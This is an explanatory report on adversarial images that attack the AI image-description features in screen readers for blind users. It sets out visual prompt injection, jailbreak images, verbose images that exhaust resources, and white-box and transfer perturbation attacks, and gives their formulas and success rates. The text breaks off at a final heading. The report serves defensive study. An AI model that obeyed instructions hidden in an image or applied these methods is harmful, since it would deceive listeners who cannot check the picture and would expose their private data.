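# Safeguards against adversarial image inputs to multimodal AI models

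## What happens to a picture when software describes it?

An image-description feature passes a picture to an AI model and returns a description in words, either when the user asks or automatically. Browsers, phones and desktop operating systems now include such features, mainly for people who are blind or have low vision. The newer ones use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text (many papers call them multimodal large language models). Whoever controls the picture has some influence over what the model writes. A crafted image is a picture that someone has altered or composed to exploit that influence. The model may then describe the picture falsely, or follow an instruction in the picture and ignore the user's. Judging the safeguards against such images requires knowing how a picture on a page becomes a description the user hears.

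### Alt text

A screen reader is software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille. For pictures it relies on alt text, a short description in the page's code that sighted visitors rarely see. Many web authors leave it out, so the screen reader announces "image" or "unlabeled graphic", or reads out the file name, as Google's *Using AI to give people who are blind the “full picture”* explains. A site that depends on its pictures can then become unusable. Zhang and Lillianfeld (2024), in *TalkBack uses Gemini Nano to increase image accessibility*, report that the average user of TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones, encounters 90 unlabelled images a day. The post doesn't explain how Google arrived at this figure.

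Google concedes that a machine's description of a picture is worse than a person's, because a person can add context. A web page's author knows why the page includes a photograph of a man at a lectern, while a model can only describe what the photograph shows. But when the author has written no description, the alternative to a machine's is often none at all, and people have used the machine's. Chrome produced more than 10 million descriptions in the months of testing before Google announced the feature. Listeners who cannot see a picture rely on the description and cannot check it against the picture, which makes the service both valuable to them and worth attacking.

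### From the page to the server

A visitor who uses a screen reader can turn on Chrome's image descriptions to get a description of a picture that lacks alt text, such as a photograph of a café's menu. The code for the first part of this process is public because Google builds Chrome on an open-source project, Chromium. According to that code (Chromium, 2019), the process starts when the page loads, before the visitor has reached the picture. Chrome first looks for a description it has already stored for the same image and language. If it finds none, it copies the pixels it has decoded for display.

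Chrome then shrinks any picture with more pixels than the image-processing code in Chromium (2019) allows. If the limit is P_max pixels and the picture has P, Chrome multiplies the width and the height by √(P_max / P), so a picture with four times the permitted number ends up half as wide and half as high. Chrome encodes the result as a JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. Both steps can degrade small print on the menu. They can also degrade a perturbation, which is a change to pixel values, usually too small to see, that an attacker has computed to alter the model's output. The perturbation has to survive both steps to work here.

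Chrome sends the JPEGs to Google's servers in batches, with each image's web address but no cookies or user identifier. On the default route, the server returns several separate results. One is the text in the picture, extracted by optical character recognition (OCR). If the picture is large enough and not too elongated, the server also returns a caption or labels for the objects in it. Chromium discards any word whose confidence score falls below a threshold and joins the rest. If the server flags the picture as adult content, the visitor gets an error instead of a description. Otherwise, the screen reader speaks the description or sends it to a braille display. In Google's examples from the launch, the captions begin with "Appears to be".

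The visitor supplies only a language preference in this request. Someone who tampers with the menu photograph can try to falsify what the visitor hears, but the request contains no question or conversation to hijack. At launch, Google described a set of specialised models, some for text, some for objects, and one that could express the main idea of a picture in a sentence. Chromium also contains a route to a different description service, which was still off by default in February 2026.

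### Inside a vision-language model

In TalkBack, a vision-language model writes the detailed descriptions, and the picture goes through other stages. The makers of the large commercial models have not disclosed their designs, but open models show how the parts can fit together, and the commercial ones probably rest on similar ideas. LLaVA, released in 2023, is one of the simplest open models.

The first version of LLaVA reduces every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Its vision encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into long lists of numbers called vectors, divides this into 16 rows of 16 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. For each of the 256 squares, the encoder produces a vector that records what the square shows in the context of its surroundings. LLaVA takes this encoder unchanged from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The language model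 cannot use CLIP's vectors directly because they differ in length from the vectors it uses for words. A further component, the projection, therefore multiplies each vector *z* by a matrix *W* of trained numbers to produce a vector *h* = *Wz* of the right length.

The text arrives separately. A person who taps a "describe" button has typed nothing, so the software has to supply the request itself, in the form of a fixed prompt that asks for a description. (Neither Google's nor Microsoft's help pages give the wording of theirs.) The language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a vector *t*. LLaVA then places the image vectors in front of the text vectors, and the language model receives a single sequence:

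*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*₂₅₆, *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₘ

From this, the model computes a probability for every possible first token of the answer, picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation for the next.

LLaVA applies the same arithmetic to image vectors and text vectors. A well-built database program receives commands and customers' entries through separate channels, so it never runs an entry as a command. LLaVA has no such separation. It follows the text and describes the picture because its developers trained it on about 158,000 examples in which the text contained a request about the picture. This training produces a strong tendency but not a rule that the software enforces, so a picture can change the answer as an instruction would if its vectors push the calculation in the same direction. In visual prompt injection, an attacker deliberately uses an image to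 make the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's, through either a perturbation or text in the picture.

Other designs mark the boundary between picture and text more clearly for the model. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (2024) puts markers before and after the image vectors. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence and feeds them in through extra layers inside the language model. In both designs, the contents of the picture still affect the choice of the next word, and no component checks whether that word describes the picture or follows an instruction in it.

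The last stage is speech, where speed matters. Zhang and Lillianfeld report that the version of Google's model used in TalkBack in 2024 accepted pictures at 512 or 768 pixels. At 512, the first token came almost two seconds sooner, but the description had less detail. Google chose 768 pixels for the extra detail and hid some of the delay by sending each token to the speech software as soon as the model produced it, so the listener hears the start of a description before the model has finished it. A safeguard that had to inspect the whole text first would bring the delay back.

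### Chrome, TalkBack and Narrator in 2026

All three products have help pages, and some of those pages lag behind the software.

Chrome has changed least. According to Google's *Get image descriptions on Chrome*, users opt in for one page or all pages and receive the descriptions only as speech or braille. Google's *More accessible web images arrive in 10 new languages* adds that the system was built for natural images and is unlikely to describe sketches, memes or screenshots. Google's documents differ on which images Chrome sends to Google, which matters considerably to someone who opens a page of private photographs. The help page refers to unlabelled images, but according to the privacy note in the Chromium code, Chrome sends "all images on the page".

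In 2024, TalkBack used Gemini Nano on the phone to write automatic descriptions and the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash on a server for users who wanted more. In May 2025, Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* announced that users could now ask questions about an image. *What's new with TalkBack 16.0* describes this function, "Ask Gemini", which takes spoken or typed questions, and a separate command that describes the entire screen. Both worked only in English at first, but *What's new with TalkBack 16.1* lists almost 40 languages for the next version. By July 2026, *What's new with TalkBack 17.0* named Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the model for image and screen descriptions, without distinguishing automatic descriptions from requested ones. The whole-screen command gives attackers more opportunities, because a crafted image anywhere on the screen becomes part of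 the model's input.

Microsoft's "rich image descriptions" are a feature of Narrator, the screen reader in Windows. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about rich image descriptions*, last updated in June 2025, limits them to test versions of Windows on certain Copilot+ PCs, computers that can run AI models locally, but this is out of date. In January 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7535 (Dev & Beta Channels)* announced a second way for testers to get descriptions, through the company's Copilot assistant, on every Windows 11 device outside the European Economic Area. The local descriptions began rolling out gradually with the April 30 preview update, according to Devicebase's *KB5083806* (2026), a repost of Microsoft's release notes.

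| | Chrome | TalkBack | Narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a description | Loading a page, once the user has opted in | The menu command "Describe image"; on Pixel 9 and later phones, also moving the focus to an image in a supported app | A key command, for one image or for the full screen |
| Where the model runs | Google's servers | On request, Google's servers; for automatic descriptions, the phone, in the 2024 design that Zhang and Lillianfeld describe | On Copilot+ PCs, the computer itself; through Copilot, Microsoft's online service |
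| Whether the company keeps the picture | No, according to Google | Google processes the picture, then deletes it | Microsoft makes no statement in its FAQ or release notes |
| Follow-up questions | None; the request has no field for a question | Yes, through "Ask Gemini" | Yes, through Copilot |

The TalkBack entries on triggers and deletion come from Google's *Use image descriptions in TalkBack*, which does not say how soon images are deleted. Narrator's Copilot path gives the user more control over what leaves the machine. Copilot opens with the image ready, and Microsoft states that Narrator shares it only after the user chooses to describe it. Running the model on the user's own device avoids the question of retention but does not by itself make the model harder to fool.

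When a user asks follow-up questions about a picture, the image vectors ordinarily stay in the sequence, so a crafted image can distort each answer. If the user grows suspicious and asks the model to confirm its description, the same model answers from the same pixels, so the confirmation may be distorted too. People listening to Chrome's image descriptions cannot ask follow-up questions, so they have no way to probe a doubtful description, though they also cannot be misled by a second answer.

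*Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that on October 1 Google began rolling out Guided Vision, which describes the live view from a phone's camera to blind and low-vision users and tells them to pan, tilt or step back for a better view. Its input is whatever is in front of the camera rather than a picture on a screen, so it can include a sign or sticker that a stranger has put there.

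### Terms for attacks and their results

Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows or can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internal parameters and calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and may only be able to submit pictures and read the replies, as is usually the case for an outsider attacking Chrome's servers. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around that limit by developing the attack on one model, often a public one such as CLIP, and using it against another. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned to defeat the particular defence being tested. A defence that stops older attacks may fail against an adaptive one, so results from tests that don't include adaptive attacks deserve less trust.

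The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but research teams define success differently. One team may count any wrong description of the café's menu, while another may count only descriptions that contain the exact false price the attacker chose. A 60 percent rate under the first definition can represent a weaker attack than a 20 percent rate under the second.

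## Who can misuse image description, and for what?

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. For crafted images, it depends mostly on who controls the image and who is harmed if the attack works. A stranger may publish an image to deceive the person who hears its description. A user may submit an image to get something from the provider that it doesn't offer. Either may also craft an image that produces a very long description at someone else's expense.

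### A stranger's picture and an honest user

Schlarmann and Hein (2023) noted in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that most work at the time concerned malicious users, and asked whether third parties could harm honest users. Their attacker posts an altered picture online to make the model's caption spread a false story or send people to a malicious website. The attack requires the model's internal parameters, which anyone can download for an open model such as OpenFlamingo, the one they tested. They changed each pixel value by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps, which people can hardly see. For every test picture, the model then produced a sentence telling the reader to reset a password. A longer false claim, about the side effects of vaccination, appeared in 84 percent of the outputs.

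Schlarmann and Hein kept their changes to images small so that a sighted user would not notice them. An attacker targeting a blind user can make larger changes, because the image only has to get past sighted people who might intervene, such as a website's moderators.

An attacker without the model's parameters can put text in the picture instead. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, in *Image-based Prompt Injection*. They sent it pictures with no question attached and counted an attempt as successful when it replied with the attacker's text instead of a description. Twelve wordings in conspicuous purple letters succeeded in 73 to 100 percent of attempts. When the team blended the letters into the background to hide them from people, the best configuration succeeded 64 percent of the time.

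Image-description features make this kind of trial and error easy. A "describe" button sends the same prompt for every user, so an attacker can install the software and keep testing a picture with the prompt the victim will use.

Someone who controls a whole web page can more simply write false alt text for the screen reader to speak. A crafted image is more useful when the attacker controls the picture but not the page around it, such as a photograph in a marketplace listing, an attachment, or a sticker in front of a phone's camera. The listener may also trust a model's description more than a stranger's caption. Schlarmann and Hein argue that people might believe a manipulated caption because the model is usually reliable on other pictures. At worst, the listener hands over a password, pays a fraudster or acts on a false health warning. Both teams ran laboratory tests on photographs from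 research collections, and neither reports a real victim.

### Users who want forbidden output

A jailbreak image comes from the user, who wants output that the provider forbids, such as help with fraud or violence. The user doesn't need to hide the attack from a victim, sees each reply immediately and can try again, so knowing the model's internals helps but isn't necessary. The worst result is usable help with a serious crime, whose victims may never have used the software.

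Providers train their models to refuse such requests, but this training is commonly strongest for text, according to a survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, explain why it works less well for images. Early models such as LLaVA 1.5 relied mainly on the refusal training of their underlying language model, with little added for images. Further training for other tasks can weaken what a model has learned about refusing. Pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker has a vast number of variations to search. A user can also split a harmful request so that the text names an action and the image shows its object, each harmless on its own.

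Ren and colleagues also looked inside LLaVA while it processed a harmful request drawn as a picture of text. The model couldn't read the words out correctly. The researchers then took the vector *h* that LLaVA computes for each square of the picture and looked for the word *w* whose own vector *t*<sub>w</sub> points in the most similar direction:

*w*\* = argmax<sub>w</sub> cos(*h*, *t*<sub>w</sub>)

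The closest words included "illegal", "organ" and "method". So the language model had received the gist of the request without its exact wording, and refusal training on typed sentences may not work on a request in that form.

On FigStep, a collection of harmful requests drawn this way, Qwen 2.5 VL complied outright in 60 percent of cases, LLaVA in 48, InternVL 2.5 in 22 and Llama 3.2 Vision in 4. Llama's low figure doesn't prove it is safe, because 84 percent of its replies neither refused nor followed the request. Many studies calculate the attack success rate as one minus the refusal rate, which would give Llama 88 percent instead of 4. Ren and colleagues say built-in OCR makes models more resistant, but their own results are mixed, since Qwen has OCR and complied more often than LLaVA, which lacks it.

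In two more recent studies, attacks that used pictures succeeded no more often than attacks that used only text. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercially available models on 363 scenarios written by experienced testers, each in a text-only version and a version with a picture. People rated the replies. The text versions succeeded in 26.0 percent of trials and the picture versions in 24.4 percent. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, each on 16,320 combinations of request, wording and picture. Typed requests succeeded 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.6 percent for the same requests drawn as images. Most of the gap remained after the team excluded inputs that the models had misunderstood.

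Pictures helped attackers in Wang and colleagues' tests when they made a request look authorised. Attacks succeeded 34.8 percent of the time with no picture, 37.0 percent with a blank image and 47.7 percent with a picture of an authorisation document, so the document's content accounted for most of the increase. Wording had a larger effect, with a gap of over 40 percentage points between the most and least effective ways of framing the same request.

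The rate of harmful replies for a single model can differ widely between studies. GPT-5 gave harmful replies in 14.7 percent of Ford and colleagues' trials but in 2.2 percent of Wang and colleagues', the lowest rate among the 16 models Wang's team tested. The highest was 78.4 percent, for GLM-4.6V. Wang's team counted only replies that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness, and GPT-5 scored the replies, including its own. Ford's team counted any reply that a human rater placed above "not at all harmful". The two studies also used different scenarios.

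Ford and colleagues also compared the models with their predecessors on the same scenarios, and report that attacks now succeed less often against three of the four model families. For OpenAI's models, they report that the success rate fell from 19.2 percent for GPT-4o to 14.7 percent for GPT-5, but the older figure covers only English, while the newer one averages English and Spanish. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18.1 percent. The English success rate fell from 30.1 to 17.7 percent for text attacks but rose from 8.4 to 18.6 percent for attacks with pictures. The Claude models show a weaker version of the same pattern, while the Pixtral and Qwen models became harder to attack with either text or pictures. The older ratings come from a separate study, so small changes may be noise. The rise in successful picture attacks on OpenAI's models is harder to dismiss because the rate more than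 doubled, and it suggests that better refusals for text don't necessarily protect a model against pictures.

The evidence of real use is stronger for jailbreaking than for any other abuse in this threat model. Schlarmann and Hein already treated successful jailbreaks by malicious users as an established fact in 2023. In the 2026 studies, the targets were models that the public can use, but the attackers were researchers and none of the targets was a dedicated image-description feature.

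A user may also want a free general-purpose chatbot, which is harmless but not what the provider means to offer. If a description service runs on a vision-language model, the user can submit a picture of a homework question and hope to get the answer instead of a description. The user only needs to know that text in a picture can act as a command. At worst, somebody automates the trick and the provider pays for a large number of unrelated queries. The provider might then require sign-ins or set daily limits, which would burden the people who need descriptions.

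How much a user could gain depends on the product. Chrome's default route doesn't use a chatbot, and TalkBack's "Ask Gemini" already accepts questions, so a user would gain little from misusing either. The most exposed service would be one that is free, requires no account and connects a large model to a single "describe" button. None of the studies above measured this kind of abuse, so it remains plausible but undocumented.

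### Pictures that run up the bill

A vision-language model stops writing only when it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit set by the operator. Each token takes computing time, so longer replies take more, roughly in proportion to their length. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) used image perturbations to make the end marker less probable at every step. With full access to four open models, they made the outputs about eight times as long. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) also pushes the model into repeating itself and reports over 367 times the normal number of tokens, but only when the operator relaxes the length limit.

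Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, kept a limit of 512 tokens and tuned the picture and the typed prompt together. On one collection of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B normally took 4.6 seconds and wrote 80 words per picture, but under attack it took 24 seconds and wrote 441 words. BLIP-2, an older model, went from 0.4 seconds to almost 20. Its proportional increase was much larger mainly because its normal captions are only eight words long. An attacker can't edit the prompt behind a "describe" button, but altering the picture alone still raised Qwen's estimated energy use 3.9 times, compared with 5.8 times when both were altered.

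To get these results, the attacker needs the target model's parameters or those of a similar model. Ni and colleagues' attack transferred fairly well among five open models but poorly to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a large commercial model. Gemini's median reply was only 7 percent longer than normal, and fewer than a fifth of its replies grew by more than 20 percent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, that white-box methods dominate this field, which leaves commercial systems little studied.

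The natural targets are free and flat-rate services, where the provider bears the extra cost. Ni and colleagues point out that on a service that charges by usage, the attacker may mainly inflate their own bill. Preparing the attack also takes a lot of computation. Building one picture and prompt for Qwen took nearly an hour on a single graphics card and used about 28 times as much energy as the model then used to answer it. The attacker therefore has to reuse the result many times before the provider uses more energy than the attacker did, and an operator can respond to repeated copies of the same input with a stored answer.

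At worst, an attack slows down the service or makes it fail for everybody. Ni and colleagues ran four copies of Qwen that were already 80 percent busy with ordinary requests. The system became overloaded when attack requests reached about 5 percent of traffic.

A stranger can also publish a verbose image, which makes the listener sit through a longer description. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the 2024 method lengthened Qwen's average description from 80 words to 252, which takes more than a minute and a half to hear at 150 words a minute. Gao and colleagues found invented details in such long outputs, so the longer description may also mislead the listener. When the model runs on the user's phone, the extra computation drains the battery and costs the provider nothing.

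All these results come from laboratories. The closest real event in Zhang and colleagues' survey was a service disruption at the Chinese company DeepSeek after it launched its R1 model. The disruption came from heavy traffic and from underestimating how much computation the model's long reasoning would need, not from an attack.

### One picture, three kinds of software

Suppose a seller on a second-hand marketplace uploads a photograph of a sofa with an instruction hidden in it, and the model follows the instruction. The harm depends on what else is in the model's input and what the software does with the model's output.

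A blind shopper first opens the photograph with a reader that can only describe images. The model receives a fixed prompt and the picture, and speech software reads its output aloud. The seller can use the photograph to make the shopper hear that the sofa is new, or that buyers must confirm their bank details by phone. But the seller learns nothing about her, and the lie harms her only if she believes it.

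She then gives the same photograph to a chat assistant that has her name, her address and an earlier conversation about a late payment to her bank. The assistant places this text in the same sequence as the picture's vectors, so the hidden instruction can cause the model to use it. The model can now add her name and the late payment to the false message, even if the seller knew neither. The reply might also include a link with her details in the URL, which would send them to the seller if she opened it or if the app loaded it automatically.

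Finally, she asks for a description of the sofa from an agent that can read her messages and send new ones. The attack no longer needs her cooperation. The agent could send her address to the seller, ask her friends for money in her name, or forward the photograph so that her friends' agents receive the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe laboratory attacks with related effects, though they do not describe them as image attacks. In one, called CORBA, prompts copy themselves from agent to agent. In another, LeechHijack, an agent does computing work for the attacker while its visible answers look normal.

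The expected loss from each attempt is the probability that the picture takes control of the model multiplied by the loss when it does. An agent that obeys the picture a tenth as often as the description-only reader is still twice as dangerous if each success does 20 times the damage. Nagaraja and colleagues sent the model only a picture, so their 64 percent success rate gives an idea of the probability for the description-only reader. We can't assume the same rate for the assistant or the agent, because their input also contains the user's question, private text and other instructions, which may strengthen or weaken the instruction in the picture.

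## How can changes too small to see alter a description?

The sofa seller in the last example hid an instruction in a photograph. A seller can also falsify the description without hiding any words, by changing the photograph's pixel values so slightly that a sighted visitor still sees the same torn sofa while the model describes something else. The reported success rate depends heavily on whether the attacker has the model's parameters, and also on how closely researchers require the description to match the intended lie.

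### How far a pixel may move

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget ε is the most that an attacker may change any of these numbers, written as a fraction of 255. At ε = 1/255, a value of 120 may become 119 or 121, and at 16/255 it may become anything from 104 to 136.

Call the original picture *x* and the changes *δ*, with one entry *δ*ᵢ for each number in the file. The attacker's software then has a constrained optimisation problem to solve:

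minimise *L*(*x* + *δ*) subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

The loss *L* is a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. It can measure how improbable a false sentence is under the model, or how much the vision encoder's vectors for the altered picture differ from those for another picture.

The budget limits the size of each change but not how many values change. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and the attacker can alter all of them. If *g*ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with value *i*, then small changes *δ*ᵢ alter the loss by roughly Σ *g*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ. The attacker gets the largest drop, about ε Σ |*g*ᵢ|, by moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the loss. Each term may be negligible, but all 150,528 of them add up. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its effects on the loss mostly cancel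 out.

The rates shift as the picture changes, so the software takes many small steps, recalculates the rates after each one, and trims any change that exceeds the budget.

### Attacks with access to the model

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the rates exactly, and Schlarmann and Hein had them for OpenFlamingo. Their 2023 paper is the first clear statement that changes too small to notice can make a caption harm an honest user. Other researchers had already fooled older captioning systems, and a team working at the same time also studied third-party attackers but did not limit how visible the changes could be.

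The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the loss becomes

*L* = −Σₗ log *p*(*ŷ*ₗ | *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₗ₋₁, *x* + *δ*)

where *ŷ*ₗ is token number *l* of the false sentence. Every extra token adds a term that the attacker has to reduce, so long lies are harder to force than short ones.

With pixel changes of up to 4/255, the request to reset a password and the longer claim about vaccination both usually appeared in the model's output. At 1/255, the password request still appeared in 52 percent of outputs, but the vaccination claim appeared in only 4 percent. Showing the model four other captioned pictures beforehand made almost no difference when the attacker could alter only the picture to be described.

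The rates at 1/255 also depend on how long the attack runs. In a separate test on 100 pictures, success rose from 12 percent after 100 steps to 56 percent after 500 and 83 percent after 5,000. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 steps for their main results because more would have taken too much computing time, so an attacker with more of it would probably succeed more than 4 percent of the time with the longer sentence.

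An attacker who only wants the description to be wrong has an easier task. They make the correct caption improbable and accept whatever replaces it. At 1/255, the description of one picture changed from a herd of horses grazing in a field to a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. CIDEr measures how many phrases a caption shares with captions that people wrote for the same picture. The model's average CIDEr score fell from 84 to 9.6 at 1/255, and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions shuffled at random among the pictures score about 3, so at 4/255 the model's captions scored lower than human captions written for other pictures.

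The team ran the same kind of attack on VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. OpenFlamingo's accuracy fell from 17.9 to 3.1 percent at 1/255. The model was evidently poor at such questions even without an attack, and current models start with much higher accuracy.

In these experiments, the software computed a new perturbation for every picture. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) removed the need for this when attacking BLIP, a captioning model from Salesforce, again with full access to the parameters. BLIP divides a picture into 577 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and altering seven of them made the model produce the attacker's chosen caption in 94 to 96 percent of tests. The alteration is universal, meaning that the same seven patches work on almost any photograph. Parekh computed them from 20 pictures and tested them on others, so an attacker could compute them once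 and paste them into thousands of images.

Each target caption was "a picture of a" followed by one chosen word. Some of the words were racial slurs, or slang that gets past websites' word filters, so a listener could hear abuse instead of a description of a harmless photograph. With only three altered patches, the success rate ranged from 14 percent for "bulbs" to 80 percent for "bottle". Each test set contained 50 pictures, so a single picture changes a rate by two percentage points.

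*CaptionFool* adapts a method that limits how many patches of the picture change but not how much each pixel within them changes, so it has no ε. The altered patches appear as small squares of noise covering about 1.2 percent of the picture, which a moderator might notice or might mistake for file damage. When Parekh scattered the changes across the picture to make them look more natural, the attack had to alter 25 to 35 percent of the pixels to work equally well.

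These two studies assume that the attacker has access to the model's parameters, as anyone does when a developer builds a description feature on an open model. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep their parameters private, so an outsider has to rely on a transfer attack.

### Why a perturbation carries over to another model

A transfer attack on a closed model starts with open vision encoders. Researchers call them surrogates because they stand in for the closed model's unknown encoder. The attacker also picks a target picture *x*ₜ, say a photograph of a bicycle, and alters the photograph of the sofa until the surrogates produce similar vectors for both:

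minimise Σₘ *D*(*f*ₘ(*x* + *δ*), *f*ₘ(*x*ₜ)) subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

Here *f*ₘ is the *m*th surrogate, and *D* is a distance between vectors, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker then gives the finished picture to the closed model, whose encoder may make the same mistake.

A perturbation made for one encoder may also work on another, depending on what the two have in common. Encoders that learn from similar photographs tend to rely on many of the same visual cues, such as the outline of a wheel or the texture of fur. A perturbation that imitates those cues can affect any encoder that uses them, including one the attacker has never seen. But a perturbation can also exploit a quirk of one encoder's training, and then it works only on that encoder. Optimizing against several surrogate encoders at once makes this less likely, because a change lowers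 the total loss by much only if most of them respond to it.

Let **g** be the direction of change that most improves the match on the surrogates, and **g**ᵥ the corresponding direction for the closed model. A small step of size *α* along **g** improves the match on the closed model by roughly *α*⟨**g**ᵥ, **g**⟩. The change transfers if this quantity is positive, which it is when the two directions broadly agree. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about one part of their attack that assumes such agreement, but they acknowledge that the proof doesn't show whether any particular closed model meets the assumption. Outsiders can't compute **g**ᵥ to check, so the case for shared cues rests on experiments.

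The clearest of these comes from Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, FRA-Attack, normally uses three versions of CLIP as surrogate models. With all three, it succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 43 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 82 percent. With only one, the rates were 6, 14 and 23 percent. Each test used only about 100 pictures, but the differences are far too large to be noise.

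Several teams also try to keep the perturbation out of fine detail, where they expect individual encoders to differ most. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with a coarse version of the target picture and adds detail later. Yuan and colleagues filter fine detail out of each step, with modest and uneven benefit. Without the filter, the attack's success rate fell by about five points on GPT-5.4 and four on Claude Opus 4.6, but rose by two on Gemini 3 Flash.

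Variation in brightness and colour matters more. Jia's team optimises the perturbation to work on darker, brighter and differently tinted copies of the picture as well as on the original. Without this step, average success on six closed models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 percent in a test of 100 pairs of pictures. It fell almost as far, to 69.2 percent, when the attack matched the encoder's summary of the whole picture but not the vectors for its parts.

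An attacker can prepare a picture this way without sending any queries to the closed model, so limits on the number of requests, or checks for repeated uploads of near-identical pictures, can't catch the preparation. It also takes little computing time. Yuan and colleagues report that 1,000 pictures took three hours on four high-end graphics cards, or about 43 seconds of one card's time per picture.

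### Closed models in 2026

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack, IAU-FOA, on five recent commercial models with a budget of 16/255. They used the same 1,000 pairs of images for each model, pairing an ordinary photograph to alter with a randomly chosen target picture. The model described the altered photograph and the target separately, in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the team counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success.

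The average success rate was 66.7 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the easiest to fool, at 81.2 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 75.6 percent. The three versions of GPT-5.6 were harder to fool, at 61.4 percent for Sol, 59.6 for Terra and 55.7 for Luna. The attacker doesn't seem to need a target that resembles the original photograph. In the team's tests on 12 earlier models, the original and target images were only marginally more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones.

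The average on six slightly older closed models was higher, at 75.0 percent, but the team had used those models to choose the attack's settings, which may have inflated the result. It apparently didn't use the five newer models this way, so their average of 66.7 percent is a better estimate of how the attack would do on a model it wasn't tuned for.

Newer models seem somewhat more resistant, at least to older attacks. MPCAttack, the strongest of seven earlier methods that Jia's team re-ran, succeeded 45.3 percent of the time against GPT-5.5 but 25.0 to 31.5 percent against the GPT-5.6 versions. IAU-FOA made up most of that drop. A provider that tested GPT-5.6 only with MPCAttack would have underestimated the model's exposure to attack by about half.

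There is some reason to trust the measurements. Yuan's team and Jia's team each ran the same three earlier attacks against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their success rates for each attack and model differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Chance matches between unrelated descriptions are also rare. In tests by Yuan's team, four attacks that hardly affected the closed models passed the 0.5 mark in no more than 1 percent of cases.

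Extra reasoning did not protect the models. Yuan's team tested three of them with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. For each model, FRA-Attack's success rate differed by less than three points between the two modes. The team suggests that the perturbation corrupts what the model perceives, so later reasoning has no correct information to work from. This supports the earlier worry about asking a model to check its own description, although neither team tested follow-up questions.

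Neither team tested a screen reader. TalkBack uses Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Of the models tested, the most closely related were Gemini 2.5 Flash, against which FRA-Attack succeeded in 67.4 percent of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, against which IAU-FOA succeeded in 78.9 percent. The test photographs showed natural scenes. Yuan and colleagues caution that their method isn't designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text, so its results are little evidence of how it would perform on a menu or a picture of a letter.

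### Is 16/255 too small to see?

Schlarmann and Hein used only budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 and described 16/255 as large. The transfer studies use 16/255 as standard, and their attacks lose most of their success at smaller budgets. The white-box column in the table below shows how often OpenFlamingo produced the exact sentence about resetting a password. The transfer column shows FRA-Attack's average success rate on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, where a similarity score above 0.5 counts as success.

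| Budget ε | Range for a brightness of 120 | White-box attack, exact sentence | Transfer attack, similar description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 119–121 | 52% | not tested |
| 4/255 | 116–124 | 100% | 4% |
| 8/255 | 112–128 | not tested | 28% |
| 16/255 | 104–136 | not tested | 60% |
| 32/255 | 88–152 | not tested | 80% |

At 4/255, an attacker who had the model's parameters could make it output a chosen sentence every time, while an attacker without them rarely got a description that even loosely resembled the target. Part of this gap may come from differences between the models, since OpenFlamingo is older and much smaller than the commercial ones. But the white-box column uses a far stricter definition of success, which makes the gap more striking.

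Neither transfer study asked people whether they could see the changes. Jia's team gives measurements for only three altered pictures. The pictures' average signal-to-noise ratio was 30.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7 brightness steps per value. They averaged 0.77 on SSIM, a structural similarity scale where identical pictures score 1. Changes of this size can disappear in grass or a crowd but may show as faint mottling on a plain wall. So the high success rates on closed models come from changes that an attentive viewer might notice, and changes that are almost certainly invisible have seldom transferred.

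### What a listener would hear

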